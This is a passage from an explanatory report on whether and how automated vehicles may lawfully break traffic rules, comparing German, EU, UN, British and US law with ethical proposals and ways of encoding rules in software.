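Other offences take account of what the driver knew. In British law, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard and such a driver would find it obviously dangerous. Courts consider what the accused could be expected to notice and what they actually knew. A sensor log is more precise than a driver's memory, but even with a log, it's unclear whether software "knew" about a pedestrian it had detected with 30% confidence.

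A court's ruling also comes late for a fleet, because the company needs to know whether the law allows a maneuver before it installs the software. Unlike one driver's decision to cross a solid line, a software rule applies to every car that meets the same conditions. If 3,000 cars each cross a line once a week to pass an obstacle, and a court takes a year to rule on the first crossing, the fleet will have made about 156,000 crossings by then.

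Human drivers also benefit from leniency that may not extend to automated vehicles. Reed and colleagues observe that police often ignore small breaches or just give a warning, and that many others go unnoticed. An automated vehicle records its position and speed, so the authorities could in principle find every time it drove slightly too fast.

The necessity defence is still useful for rare events that nobody foresaw. A log of the options the car evaluated, and the harm it predicted from each, could give a court better evidence than it usually gets from a driver. But a company can't sensibly rely on an untested defence for a manoeuvre its cars perform every day.

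### The German release procedure

German law deals with part of this problem by requiring a human decision before the vehicle breaks a rule. Under section 1e(2) no. 3 of the Road Traffic Act, in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a driverless vehicle must be able to bring itself to the minimal risk condition if it could continue its journey only by violating road traffic law.

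Under no. 4, the vehicle must then propose manoeuvres that would let it continue. It must also send the technical supervisor the data she needs to decide whether to release one of them.

Under Section 1f(2) no. 1, the technical supervisor must release a manoeuvre the vehicle has indicated if the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.

This test is simpler than necessity because only the safety of the manoeuvre matters. The supervisor doesn't have to find that there is an emergency or weigh the value of the trip against the breach, so a taxi taking someone to the dentist should get the same answer at the same van as one taking someone to hospital. The clause also imposes a duty. If the data are adequate and crossing is safe, she may not leave the car where it is just because she dislikes approving a breach.

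These sections don't state that a release suspends the traffic rule. A proper release probably makes the manoeuvre lawful, since it would be odd for the law to oblige the supervisor to release a manoeuvre and then treat it as an offence. An explicit clause, like the Dutch rule that an officer's instructions outrank signs and markings, would be safer.

Under section 1e(3), if some other impairment prevents the vehicle from managing the driving task, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre herself, and the vehicle carries it out. The vehicle must still refuse if the manoeuvre she specifies is dangerous.

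The vehicle's keeper must record the number and times of all releases, so the authorities can find out how often a fleet breaks traffic rules in this way. An unplanned lane change or swerve also triggers data storage.

### The stalled van under German law

A driverless car that comes up behind the stalled van has to determine that it can continue only by breaking the law. If the van is waiting at a red light, or the car can turn into a side street before reaching it, the car can continue lawfully and no. 3 doesn't apply. The Act doesn't specify how long a van must stand still before it counts as an obstacle, so the manufacturer has to choose a waiting time.

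If the van has broken down and there is no other route, the car stops, switches on its hazard lights and proposes a path across the solid line. It should stop some way behind the van so that it has room to steer out and drivers behind can see it better.

The supervisor can release the manoeuvre only if the cameras show enough of the road beyond the van. Suppose the car has to travel 25 metres in the oncoming lane, starting from rest and accelerating at 1.5 m/s², which takes about 5.8 seconds. A motorcycle approaching at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in that time, so the car needs a clear view of at least 105 metres, before any safety margin. If a bend limits the view to 60 metres, she cannot rule out an approaching motorcycle and should not release the manoeuvre.

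The car could see further by edging out from behind the van, but that would mean crossing the line before anyone had approved it. A sensible system would propose this as a separate manoeuvre, in which the car moves half a metre over the line and stops. The supervisor could then see more of the road before deciding on the full crossing.

If she takes ten seconds to decide, a motorcycle at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time, so a lane that was clear in the first image may no longer be clear when she answers. Her release should therefore allow the car to break the rule and cross only once its own sensors show that the lane is clear.

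This procedure works only if the vehicle can stop and wait. If a child runs into the road and the car can avoid her only by swerving across the solid line, nobody has time to approve the swerve. No. 3 doesn't really fit either, because it concerns continuing the journey.

The more relevant provision is no. 2, which requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, the system must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. It may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. This most naturally means that the car may cross the line to save the child, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly, and no. 2 also requires the vehicle to be able to comply with traffic rules.

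### What EU approval requires

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving a type of fully automated vehicle. Under point 1.3 of Annex II, the automated driving system "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation", and a separate point requires it to respect speed limits. The annex's driving requirements include no exception for breaking a traffic rule to avoid harm.

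Other requirements can conflict with point 1.3. The system must adapt to safety risks, giving the highest priority to human life, and must avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. In an emergency, it must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. It may not give the lives of people outside the vehicle lower priority than those of people inside. If the car can avoid a collision only by crossing a solid line, the priority given to human life suggests that it should cross, but the regulation does not state this explicitly.

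The regulation does explicitly allow for emergencies in another rule. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers must keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s², though exceeding this limit may be appropriate in an emergency. A strict reader could conclude that the drafters meant to allow no such flexibility for traffic rules. But they are at least as likely to have left the matter to national law, because a recital preserves each member state's right to regulate how these vehicles circulate.

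The regulation lets an operator confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, without specifying whether the manoeuvre may be unlawful. The German procedure could fit within this role, but under point 5.3 a vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after the system or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is no longer present. If the cause is the van, it is still there when the supervisor releases the manoeuvre. The two sets of rules are compatible only if the cause is the lack of an authorised path, since the release authorises one. A manufacturer can't avoid this question in Germany by obtaining EU approval, because the vehicle must still meet the technical requirements of Section 1e(2).

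EU and German rules also require different records. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle must log the start and end of an intentional lane crossing, but it has to store these entries only if a more serious event, such as a collision or emergency manoeuvre, follows within 30 seconds. A car could therefore cross a solid line without incident and keep no record of it. German law requires a record of every release.

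The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 left point 1.3 unchanged. For automated parking, it added tests of whether the car gives way when leaving a space and at junctions.

### UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its framework for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework has two parts, a UN regulation and a global technical regulation, because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members. The global technical regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

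Regulation 185 is not yet in force, because the objection period in the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027.

Inside Global Tech, describing the drafts in May, lists complying with traffic laws and avoiding collisions as requirements. Connected Automated Driving reports that manufacturers must show that their systems can perform the whole driving task while following the applicable traffic rules. Neither account mentions a provision for breaking a rule to prevent harm, though a summary could easily omit one.

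Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, under the draft global technical regulation, the driving behaviour of an automated driving system "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. Sidley adds that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. It therefore wouldn't give manufacturers a figure for how much breaking a traffic rule must reduce risk to be acceptable.

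Manufacturers have to show safety with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative says the drafts rely more on this argument, the company's safety management and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. According to Inside Global Tech, the standard is a competent and careful human driver.

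A manufacturer might argue in its safety case that a careful driver would cross the line to pass a stalled van. An approval authority could answer that a careful driver obeys the markings. Even if the authority accepted the manufacturer's argument, its approval would not change the traffic code of the country where the car drives.

Draft UN guidance on GlobalAutoRegs provides for an official's permission to break a traffic rule. It requires the system to have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents.

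### The driving standard in Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be capable of travelling "safely" and "legally". It travels legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions, so the Act doesn't require perfect compliance.

This wording suits mistakes better than deliberate departures from the rules. A car that misreads one sign in a million kilometres may well have an acceptably low risk of infractions. A car programmed to cross a solid line round every stalled van might also commit few infractions per kilometre, but it would almost certainly commit one whenever it met such a van. An authority would have to decide whether only the overall rate matters or whether a planned breach is unacceptable even if it is rare.

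The Act requires the Secretary of State to publish a statement of safety principles, under which vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, says the principles will help decide whether a vehicle can be authorised for public roads. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says there are ten draft principles and that responses are due by 9 September 2026.

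The government's announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups the behaviours behind the principles into five themes: obeying traffic rules, dealing with other people on the road, controlling the vehicle, noticing and responding to hazards, and coping with different road conditions.

Two of these themes can conflict for a careful driver. If an ambulance is stuck behind her at a red light, interacting well with other road users may mean moving forward, which would break the traffic rules. Reed and colleagues write that human drivers can use their discretion to pass the light in such a case, although the rules require them to stop. Drivers do this and may go unpunished, but that doesn't mean the law permits it. The final principles would be more useful to manufacturers if they settled such conflicts.

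### The Law Commissions' three questions

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommend legal reforms. In a 2018 consultation, they asked about automated vehicles mounting the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and edging through pedestrians.

They asked whether a vehicle should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic flowing. The Highway Code's exception for emergencies plausibly covers avoiding a collision and may cover making way for an ambulance. It hardly covers getting round a badly parked lorry to shorten a queue. To use the exception, the software has to recognise the emergency and check that nobody is on the pavement.

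The speed question was whether an automated vehicle might exceed the limit within the margin that the authorities currently tolerate. Any excess is clearly an offence for an ordinary car, and the Highway Code describes the limit as an absolute maximum. The tolerance comes from how police enforce the law. If a company programmed its cars to drive at the top of that margin, a speed that police occasionally excuse in drivers would become the cars' normal speed. To allow this openly, Parliament could write an exception or the authorities could publish an enforcement policy for automated vehicles.

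The commissions also asked whether a vehicle could ever acceptably edge through pedestrians, at some risk of injuring anyone who did not move. For example, a car surrounded by a crowd leaving a football match may be stuck until the street empties if it never moves towards anyone. A human driver would probably creep forward and expect people to step aside.

An automated vehicle that edges towards pedestrians does not necessarily break a specific rule like a speed limit. Whether this is legal may depend on whether a careful and competent driver would do the same, and on how close the vehicle gets, how fast it moves and who is in front of it. The company has to put numbers on these factors in advance, so it would have a written record of the risk it had accepted for pedestrians, which a human driver never has to produce.

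Reed and colleagues studied the speed limit and the pavement in more detail and concluded that current traffic rules don't suit automated vehicles. They also rejected writing separate rules for these vehicles, partly because nobody can anticipate every situation. The German procedure partly answers that objection, because a supervisor can judge a situation that nobody anticipated if the car has time to wait for a decision.

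### American state law

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force, as Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft and explained that each country decides through its own process what to incorporate. The states set ordinary traffic rules.

The Texas Transportation Code requires an automated vehicle to be capable of complying with the state's traffic laws. A vehicle can meet this requirement and still break a rule on purpose, but the rule continues to apply to it.

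In Texas, drivers must normally keep to the right half of the road, but they may move left of centre if an obstruction makes this necessary and they yield to oncoming traffic that is an immediate hazard. This exception closely fits the case of the stalled van. However, a separate section, with its own exceptions, forbids driving to the left of no-passing markings. Software that applied the obstruction exception without checking the markings could wrongly classify the manoeuvre as lawful.

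California has been more permissive about design. Its 2018 deployment rules required manufacturers to certify that their technology was designed to comply with the state's Vehicle Code, except when necessary to enhance the safety of occupants or other road users. A manufacturer could therefore design a car to cross a line to avoid a child and still truthfully certify it. But the exception applied only to the certification and did not make crossing the line legal.

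Necessity may be a defence to that offence, though it is uncertain how a court would apply a test such as the Texan one to a company's software. In a civil claim, breaking a traffic law can count as negligence. The *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, excuses a violation if complying would have created a greater risk of physical harm, or if the person took reasonable care in trying to comply. The first excuse could help a company whose car crossed a line on purpose, while the second is more relevant to a car that misread the line. An excuse in a civil claim does not by itself cancel a traffic ticket.

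### What the vehicle may decide alone

| Legal system | What the vehicle may decide alone | What needs a human or remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | How to drive lawfully, when to stop and which manoeuvre to propose | A supervisor must release a manoeuvre that breaks a rule to continue the journey; the Act does not spell out whether an emergency swerve may break one |
| EU approval rules | How to drive lawfully, and when to brake or swerve in an emergency | No stated exception to traffic rules; an operator may confirm a proposed manoeuvre, but the rules don't specify whether it may be unlawful |
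| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | How to perform the driving task within traffic rules | Published accounts mention no power to depart from the rules for safety |
| Great Britain | How to drive with an acceptably low risk of infractions | Whether that standard permits planned breaches |
| Texas | How to drive lawfully, including when an exception in the code applies | Any other breach depends on a defence |
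| California (2018 deployment rules) | When to depart from the Vehicle Code if safety makes it necessary, as far as the design certificate is concerned | The traffic offence remains, so the breach may still need a defence |

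## Should automated vehicles be built to break traffic rules?

In most of these legal systems, a careful driver would sometimes do something the traffic code forbids. A manufacturer has to decide in advance whether to program its cars to obey every applicable rule or to allow justified departures.

### The argument for breaking rules

Inside Science's *When Driver Error Becomes Programming Error* (2015) reports an example from Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes. An illegally parked car blocks a street with double lines that drivers may not cross. Almost everyone would cross them anyway, Gerdes said, but a car whose software never breaks the law might just sit there.

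Examples like this support an argument with four steps:

1. Traffic rules exist to keep people safe and traffic orderly.
2. Nobody who writes a traffic code can foresee every situation.
3. In some situations, following the rule literally puts people at more risk than breaking it.
4. A driver who aims at safety must therefore sometimes break a rule.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The parked car is weak support for the third, because waiting behind it wastes time but isn't obviously dangerous. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay on the Stanford CIS website, has a better example. A small branch sticks out over a highway with a double yellow line, and nothing is coming the other way. A human driver would drift over the line to get past the branch. An automated car that stops abruptly to obey the line could cause a crash with the cars behind it.

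Safety alone is a reason to cross the line at the branch. Justifying it at the parked car also requires the premise that getting people to their destinations counts. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, accept that premise. They point out that a car waiting behind an obstacle becomes part of a larger obstacle for everyone else. In their view, an automated car should treat avoiding collisions as an absolute requirement but weigh traffic laws against other aims, as human drivers do. A Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments with an autonomous vehicle on a road with an obstruction and a double yellow line.

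The argument also assumes that the car can tell when breaking a rule is safer. A perfect driver should sometimes cross a solid line, but that doesn't mean a car that often misjudges the oncoming lane should be able to.

### The European expert group's three options

The European Commission asked 14 independent experts in ethics, law, philosophy and automated driving for advice. In their report, Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, agree that traffic rules are a means to road safety and not an end in themselves. They don't conclude that manufacturers may write their own exceptions. They want policymakers and researchers to use manufacturers' data to find situations in which a rule and safety conflict, and then to choose one of three responses:

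- change the rule, so that the vehicle can act safely without breaking it;
- hand control to a human, who decides whether to break the rule;
- let the vehicle break the rule if it can explain why, and leave the courts to decide whether safety justified it.

If a conflict happens every day, the natural response is to change the rule. Bonnefon and colleagues insist that a human who is handed control must have enough time and information to decide responsibly, so the vehicle itself has to decide in sudden emergencies. They want every such decision recorded so that others can examine it later.

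They rule out comfort and efficiency as reasons for breaking a rule. This makes it hard to justify breaking one to pass a stalled van, because a growing queue is mainly an efficiency problem. But they suggest that a car might acceptably mount a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which would benefit a patient or fire victim elsewhere.

The group left open the basic question of how far it is reasonable to expect software to interpret norms and balance them against each other, and asked researchers to study it. Its recommendation is therefore a procedure for finding acceptable exceptions, not yet a list of exceptions that manufacturers can use.

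### A goal function set by the public

Three members of the expert group, with two other researchers, then tried to work out how a car could make such decisions. Reed and colleagues studied the responses to the Law Commissions' questions about speeding and mounting the pavement, and found that people in the field disagreed about both.

Opponents of speeding argued that limits reflect reaction times and the force of an impact. They said people tolerate driving slightly over the limit because old speedometers were inaccurate and drivers' attention lapses, and that neither reason applies to a car that measures its speed continuously. They also argued that a driver who needs to speed to complete a manoeuvre should not have started it, or should abandon it. Supporters wanted to allow speeding in specific situations, such as finishing an overtaking manoeuvre before an oncoming car arrives, or slowing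 gradually into a lower limit instead of braking sharply. One proposal was to limit any speeding to five or ten seconds.

Opponents of letting automated vehicles mount the pavement worried about children and disabled people who might not get out of the way. A car that hits a kerb at speed can also burst a tyre or go out of control. Supporters mostly wanted to allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, or at very low speed to let others pass.

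According to Reed and colleagues, more training data would settle such cases no better than special traffic rules for automated vehicles. Examples of driving include few emergencies, and a neural network trained on them learns what drivers did but not why it was right.

Reed and colleagues propose an ethical goal function, a formula that scores the car's possible actions by how good or bad people consider them. The car then chooses the action with the highest score. Governments would set the formula after public consultation, test it in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. An international body could design the framework, and each country could choose its own values within it. Manufacturers could still make one car sportier than another, but passengers could not alter the formula. Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal for a dial that lets passengers put their own safety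 first, because a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian.

Such a formula would have to set how many hours of delay count as much as one death. Suppose that waiting behind the van delays twelve people by ten minutes each, or two hours in total, and that crossing the line carries a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. Crossing scores better if a death counts for less than 20 million hours of delay, which is about 28 lifetimes of 80 years. If a bend hides part of the road and the chance rises to 1 in 100,000, that threshold falls to 200,000 hours, or about 23 years.

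Somebody has to choose that exchange rate. If delay counted for nothing, the car should never make a trip, since every trip carries some risk. Reed and colleagues want safety to come first, but they are much clearer about who should decide than about how to weigh safety against delay. They don't propose any weights, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet supplied a suitable function.

They also discuss whether the function should guide the car all the time or only in emergencies. Limiting it to emergencies requires a definition of an emergency, which is the same problem that made rules inadequate. But if the function runs all the time, a speed limit could become one factor among many, and the car might exceed it on an ordinary drive because other factors outweighed it.

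### A duty of care to each road user

Gerdes later worked with engineers at Ford on a stricter approach. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. They set out four principles:

- Principle 0: The system keeps its duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
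- Principle 1: The system sets a traffic rule aside if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful action would avoid it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and the action breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Principle 2A: In all other situations, the system obeys every explicit rule.
- Principle 2B: Where a rule calls for judgment, for example by using the word "practicable", the system may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

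This ordering resembles a rulebook, which is a set of driving rules ranked by priority. Manas and colleagues explain that an ethical rule in a rulebook can outrank a legal one.

D'Amato and colleagues apply the principles to a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line when a pedestrian suddenly steps out. The software uses two boundaries around the car. The outer one marks the smallest gap that the car owes to another road user. The inner one is at the car's surface, or slightly beyond it to allow for sensor error. If the pedestrian is going to come inside only the outer boundary, the car must restore the gap by lawful means. If she is going to reach the inner one, a collision is imminent and the software searches for a way out in this order:

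1. It looks for a path that avoids her and obeys the traffic code.
2. If there is none, it considers paths that break the code. Such a path must keep the required gap from everyone else, and it must end in lawful driving or a safe stop.
3. If that fails too, the car brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the collision, without bringing anyone else inside the outer boundary.

The automated car crosses the double line to avoid the pedestrian if there is no other traffic, but if a car is coming the other way, it stays in its lane and brakes, even if it will hit her. It doesn't compare her likely injuries with those of the people in the oncoming car. The oncoming driver did nothing to create the danger, and the principles protect that driver from being drawn into somebody else's crash. A car guided by a goal function could cross the line despite the oncoming car if it predicted that the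 pedestrian would otherwise die and that the other car would suffer only a dented wing.

The result depends heavily on where engineers draw the outer boundary. Suppose the car could swerve round the pedestrian and return to its lane with the oncoming car still 15 metres away, without hurting anyone. It would do so if the required gap were 10 metres, but if the requirement were 20 metres, it would stay in its lane and hit her. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious boundary can take away a car's means of escape. It is reasonable to forbid the car to draw a bystander into a crash, but much harder to defend hitting a pedestrian to avoid frightening another driver.

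Under the principles, if the traffic code lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, the software may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go round it when that is reasonably safe. Courts sometimes make the rules more flexible. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Texas ruling that leaving one's lane is not an offence if it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch. However, if a rule is explicit and has no exception, the car must obey it, and a developer who thinks the rule is pointless should raise it with regulators.

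This differs markedly from the chapter Gerdes wrote with Thornton. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says an automated vehicle should be allowed to break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. Under that rule, the car in his 2015 example would have to stay stopped wherever the traffic code makes no exception for obstructions.

### Objections to planned rule-breaking

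Other road users rely on cars to do what the rules lead them to expect. People on a pavement don't watch for traffic there. But drivers also form expectations from habit, and a lawful car can surprise them. Reed and colleagues cite a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were struck from behind 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones. Goodall thought the automated vehicles' choices about where and when to stop at junctions had probably contributed. The need to be predictable is therefore a good reason for a car to stay off the pavement, but it gives the car little reason to wait behind a parked van when the drivers behind expect it to go round.

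A mistake in a coded exception also affects the whole fleet. If the 3,000 cars each cross a solid line once a week, they make 156,000 crossings a year. If the software wrongly judges the oncoming lane to be clear once in 10,000 crossings, about 16 of those will be dangerous. A single driver with the same habits and error rate would make one dangerous crossing in about 190 years. Three thousand such drivers would make as many as the fleet, but they would tend to make their mistakes in different situations, whereas every car in the fleet might fail at the same kind of bend. One software update can correct all 3,000 cars, but to find the fault before somebody is hurt, the company would have to review crossings that ended safely.

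Some critics will suspect companies of programming cars to break rules for convenience and calling it safety. A taxi company earns more when its cars don't wait, but safety and convenience are easy to confuse even without a profit motive. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts considered a car behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. Several thought the car should cross the line to overtake. Their reasons included keeping a safe distance from the cyclist, as well as steady traffic, comfort and less mental work for drivers.

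Bonnefon and colleagues answer this objection by excluding comfort and efficiency as reasons to break a rule, but somebody still has to check whether a claimed safety benefit is real. D'Amato and colleagues propose a test that is easier to audit, because an auditor can check the car's log to see whether the car predicted an imminent collision. However, the test doesn't cover slower dangers, such as impatient drivers pulling out around a car that has stopped behind a van.

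Another objection, raised in the essay on the Stanford CIS website, is that programmers bear more responsibility for a bad outcome than drivers do. People may forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way on instinct, but programmers have time to get the decision right. This is a good reason to hold programmers to a higher standard, but not to forbid every planned breach. A driver who panicked asks others to excuse a bad choice, whereas a company that programs its cars to swerve into an empty lane claims that the choice is a good one. A company that programs its cars never to cross the line has also made a deliberate choice, knowing that a child might run into the road.

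The last objection is that legislators should change bad rules instead of leaving engineers to work around them. D'Amato and colleagues add that if automated cars reliably obey the traffic code, changing the code will change how they drive, which is often untrue of human drivers. The public can also take part in changing a law more easily than in changing a company's software. In *My Car Broke the Law*, a post on the website of the technology law review MTLR, a student likewise prefers written exceptions to a system in which courts rule first and manufacturers then redesign their cars.

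This objection is convincing for situations that recur, since legislators know that vans break down. It has less force in an emergency that nobody described in advance, though a legislature could pass a general clause that lets a vehicle break a rule to prevent an imminent collision. Even Reed and colleagues want legislators to enact the goal function. The remaining disagreement is about how cars should behave until then, and D'Amato and colleagues would have them obey traffic rules except to avoid a collision.

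### Three cases compared

The proposals give similar answers when a child runs into the road and diverge as the danger becomes less immediate.

| Case | European expert group | Public goal function | Duty-of-care principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving over a line to avoid a child | Acceptable if it serves safety and the car can explain it | Very likely to favour swerving into an empty lane | Swerve if nobody else loses the gap they are owed |
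| Crossing a line to pass a stalled van | Change the rule or ask a human; saving time is not enough | Depends on the weight given to delay | Cross if the code excepts obstructions; otherwise wait |
| Speeding to match traffic | Only if it is shown to be safer | Depends on the predicted risk | Keep to the limit |

Suppose a child steps out 14 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With a 0.3-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car would still hit her at about 21 km/h. If it uses the same tyre grip to steer instead, it can move about two metres sideways before it reaches her, which may be enough to miss her. If the other lane is empty, the swerve harms nobody and only breaks the rule against crossing the lane line. Every step of the argument for breaking rules holds in this case, and the car can check the relevant facts with its own sensors.

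The stalled van is a weaker case for breaking a rule because waiting behind it is lawful and usually safe, and the main benefit of crossing the line is to keep traffic moving. Crossing can still be the right choice, since a blocked lane harms many people a little and may delay an ambulance. But the car has time to ask a remote operator, and legislators have had decades to write an exception. A manufacturer that wants its cars to cross without an operator's approval or a legal exception has to explain why it alone should decide how much danger is acceptable to avoid a delay.

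### Speeding to match traffic

Some respondents to the Law Commissions argued that a car driving at the speed limit in faster traffic frustrates other drivers, who may then overtake dangerously. Google once programmed its cars to exceed the limit where this increased safety, according to Gerdes and Thornton. *My Car Broke the Law* gives the example of a car joining a crowded highway where the only safe gap requires it to go 1 mph over the limit. A car that stays within the limit may have to brake hard at the end of the slip road, which the drivers behind won't expect.

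According to the same post, British police generally tolerate speeds up to 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 79 mph on a road with a 70 mph limit. Suppose a car keeps to 70 mph while traffic in the next lane does 79 mph, with one vehicle every 100 metres. A vehicle will pass the car every 25 seconds, or about 145 times an hour, and each lane change made to get past it adds a small risk. If the car speeds up to 79 mph, nearly all of this overtaking stops.

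Driving faster also makes any crash worse. On the same assumptions about braking, a car at 70 mph stops in about 71 metres. A car at 79 mph needs about 89 metres and is still doing about 38 mph at the point where the slower car stopped.

The available evidence does not establish that matching traffic is safer overall. Reed and colleagues cite research by Elvik and others showing that speed increases both the risk and the severity of crashes. They also describe the difference in speed between vehicles as a significant factor in severity, which favours keeping pace. Goodall's figure is not evidence either way, because he linked those rear-end collisions to stopping at junctions, not to driving at the limit. Settling the question would require comparing the crash rates, on the same roads, of otherwise similar cars that keep to the limit and cars that match faster traffic. The answer may well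 differ between a motorway and a street with pedestrians.

Automated vehicles that match the speed of surrounding traffic also affect that speed. If half the cars on a road copy the speed of the others, and human drivers keep up with both, the usual speed can gradually rise without anyone choosing it. Automated vehicles that keep to the limit would slow traffic instead, but drivers already cope with vehicles that have lower speed limits, such as heavy lorries.

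Someone who agrees that a car should swerve to avoid the child accepts that it may break a traffic rule when a crash is about a second away, no lawful action will prevent it, the breach is brief, and the car can detect that swerving endangers nobody else. A car that cruises at 79 mph for an hour meets none of these conditions. It could slow down lawfully at any time, its speeding is meant to reduce a statistical risk rather than prevent an imminent crash, and it endangers some people it has not yet detected. Supporters of speeding therefore need evidence about crash rates, which the example of the child does not provide.

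The same distinction applies to speeding. D'Amato and colleagues would let a car briefly exceed the limit to escape an imminent side impact when braking would not help, but not to change lanes.

### What people accept

Responses to the Law Commissions' consultation follow the same pattern. According to Reed and colleagues, a majority of respondents would let an automated car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed for an emergency vehicle. Only about a third would allow mounting the pavement to keep traffic moving. Some respondents could imagine speeding being safe in certain conditions, but none wanted cars to go markedly faster than the limit.

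The 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces, charities and private individuals who chose to reply, so they don't represent the public. Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate* reports that the Law Commissions described all their questions about breaking rules as controversial. Robohub's *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?* reports a reader poll in which 33% thought an autonomous car in a city should never exceed the limit, even though readers of a robotics website are presumably more comfortable with the technology than most people.

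A survey that asks whether self-driving cars may break the law lumps together the cases of the child, the van and the speeding car. *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Allowed to Break the Law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) uses a better design, with situations that differ in how acute they are. A clear public preference could help a legislature choose the weights in a goal function, such as how many hours of delay should justify a small risk to an oncoming motorcyclist, but it would not show that a manoeuvre is safe.

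## How can software decide that a rule may be broken?

People may agree that a car should cross a solid line to pass a stalled van, but someone has to turn that judgement into code before the car can act on it. The code has to measure how badly each possible manoeuvre would break the rule, then compare that breach with the manoeuvre's other effects, such as saving time or raising the risk of a crash.

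### Turning traffic law into code

Traffic law is easier to program than most law. As Prakken points out, the Dutch rules are mostly concrete, there are fairly few of them, and they seldom change. Some still require the driver's judgment. A yellow light, for example, means stop unless the car is so close that it can't reasonably stop.

Suppose two programmers code this rule for a car travelling at 50 km/h whose brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. One decides that stopping is reasonable whenever full braking at 8 m/s² would be enough, so the car must stop if it is at least 16.2 metres from the line. The other decides that it is unreasonable to expect braking harder than 3 m/s², which raises the distance to 36.3 metres. If the light turns yellow when the car is 25 metres away, the first program brakes hard and the second drives through, although both follow the text of the rule.

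Other terms are difficult for software to interpret. Dutch drivers, for example, must give way to people who move with difficulty. A human driver can usually recognize them at a glance, but software has to identify them from a few seconds of video.

Rules also conflict, and the law settles many of them with general principles that a programmer can copy. If two Dutch speed limits apply, the lower one counts. A specific exception overrides a general rule, and a statute overrides a lower regulation.

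The last principle causes trouble because one Dutch statute forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. Prakken treats this ban as an implicit exception to every detailed rule in the lower regulation, applicable whenever obeying the rule would cause danger or an obstruction. Read literally, the exception could let a car cross a solid line because waiting behind the van impedes traffic. Yet Prakken counts such a manoeuvre as illegal, though socially acceptable. A programmer would have to choose one reading, and the statute provides no formula for choosing.

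Small differences in wording can change the result even when a rule looks precise. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as formulas, ranked them, and used them to choose the better of two paths through the same scene. One rule originally required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When the team required only the car's centre point to stay there, the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons, and a different rule decided the outcome in 171. Agreement with human judgments of the same paths fell from 81% to 79%.

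### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Engineers often write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use it in a planner with 12 rules. Their rule on following distance, slightly simplified, is:

G((same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,10](starts cutting in)) ⇒ safe distance)

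G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right". O[0,10] means "at least once in the last ten time steps", which is two seconds in this planner. The formula means that, at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last two seconds, the car keeps a safe distance from it.

The part about cutting in is an exception for when another driver moves in front and leaves too short a gap, through no fault of the car behind. Without it, the car behind would immediately be breaking the rule and might brake sharply to comply.

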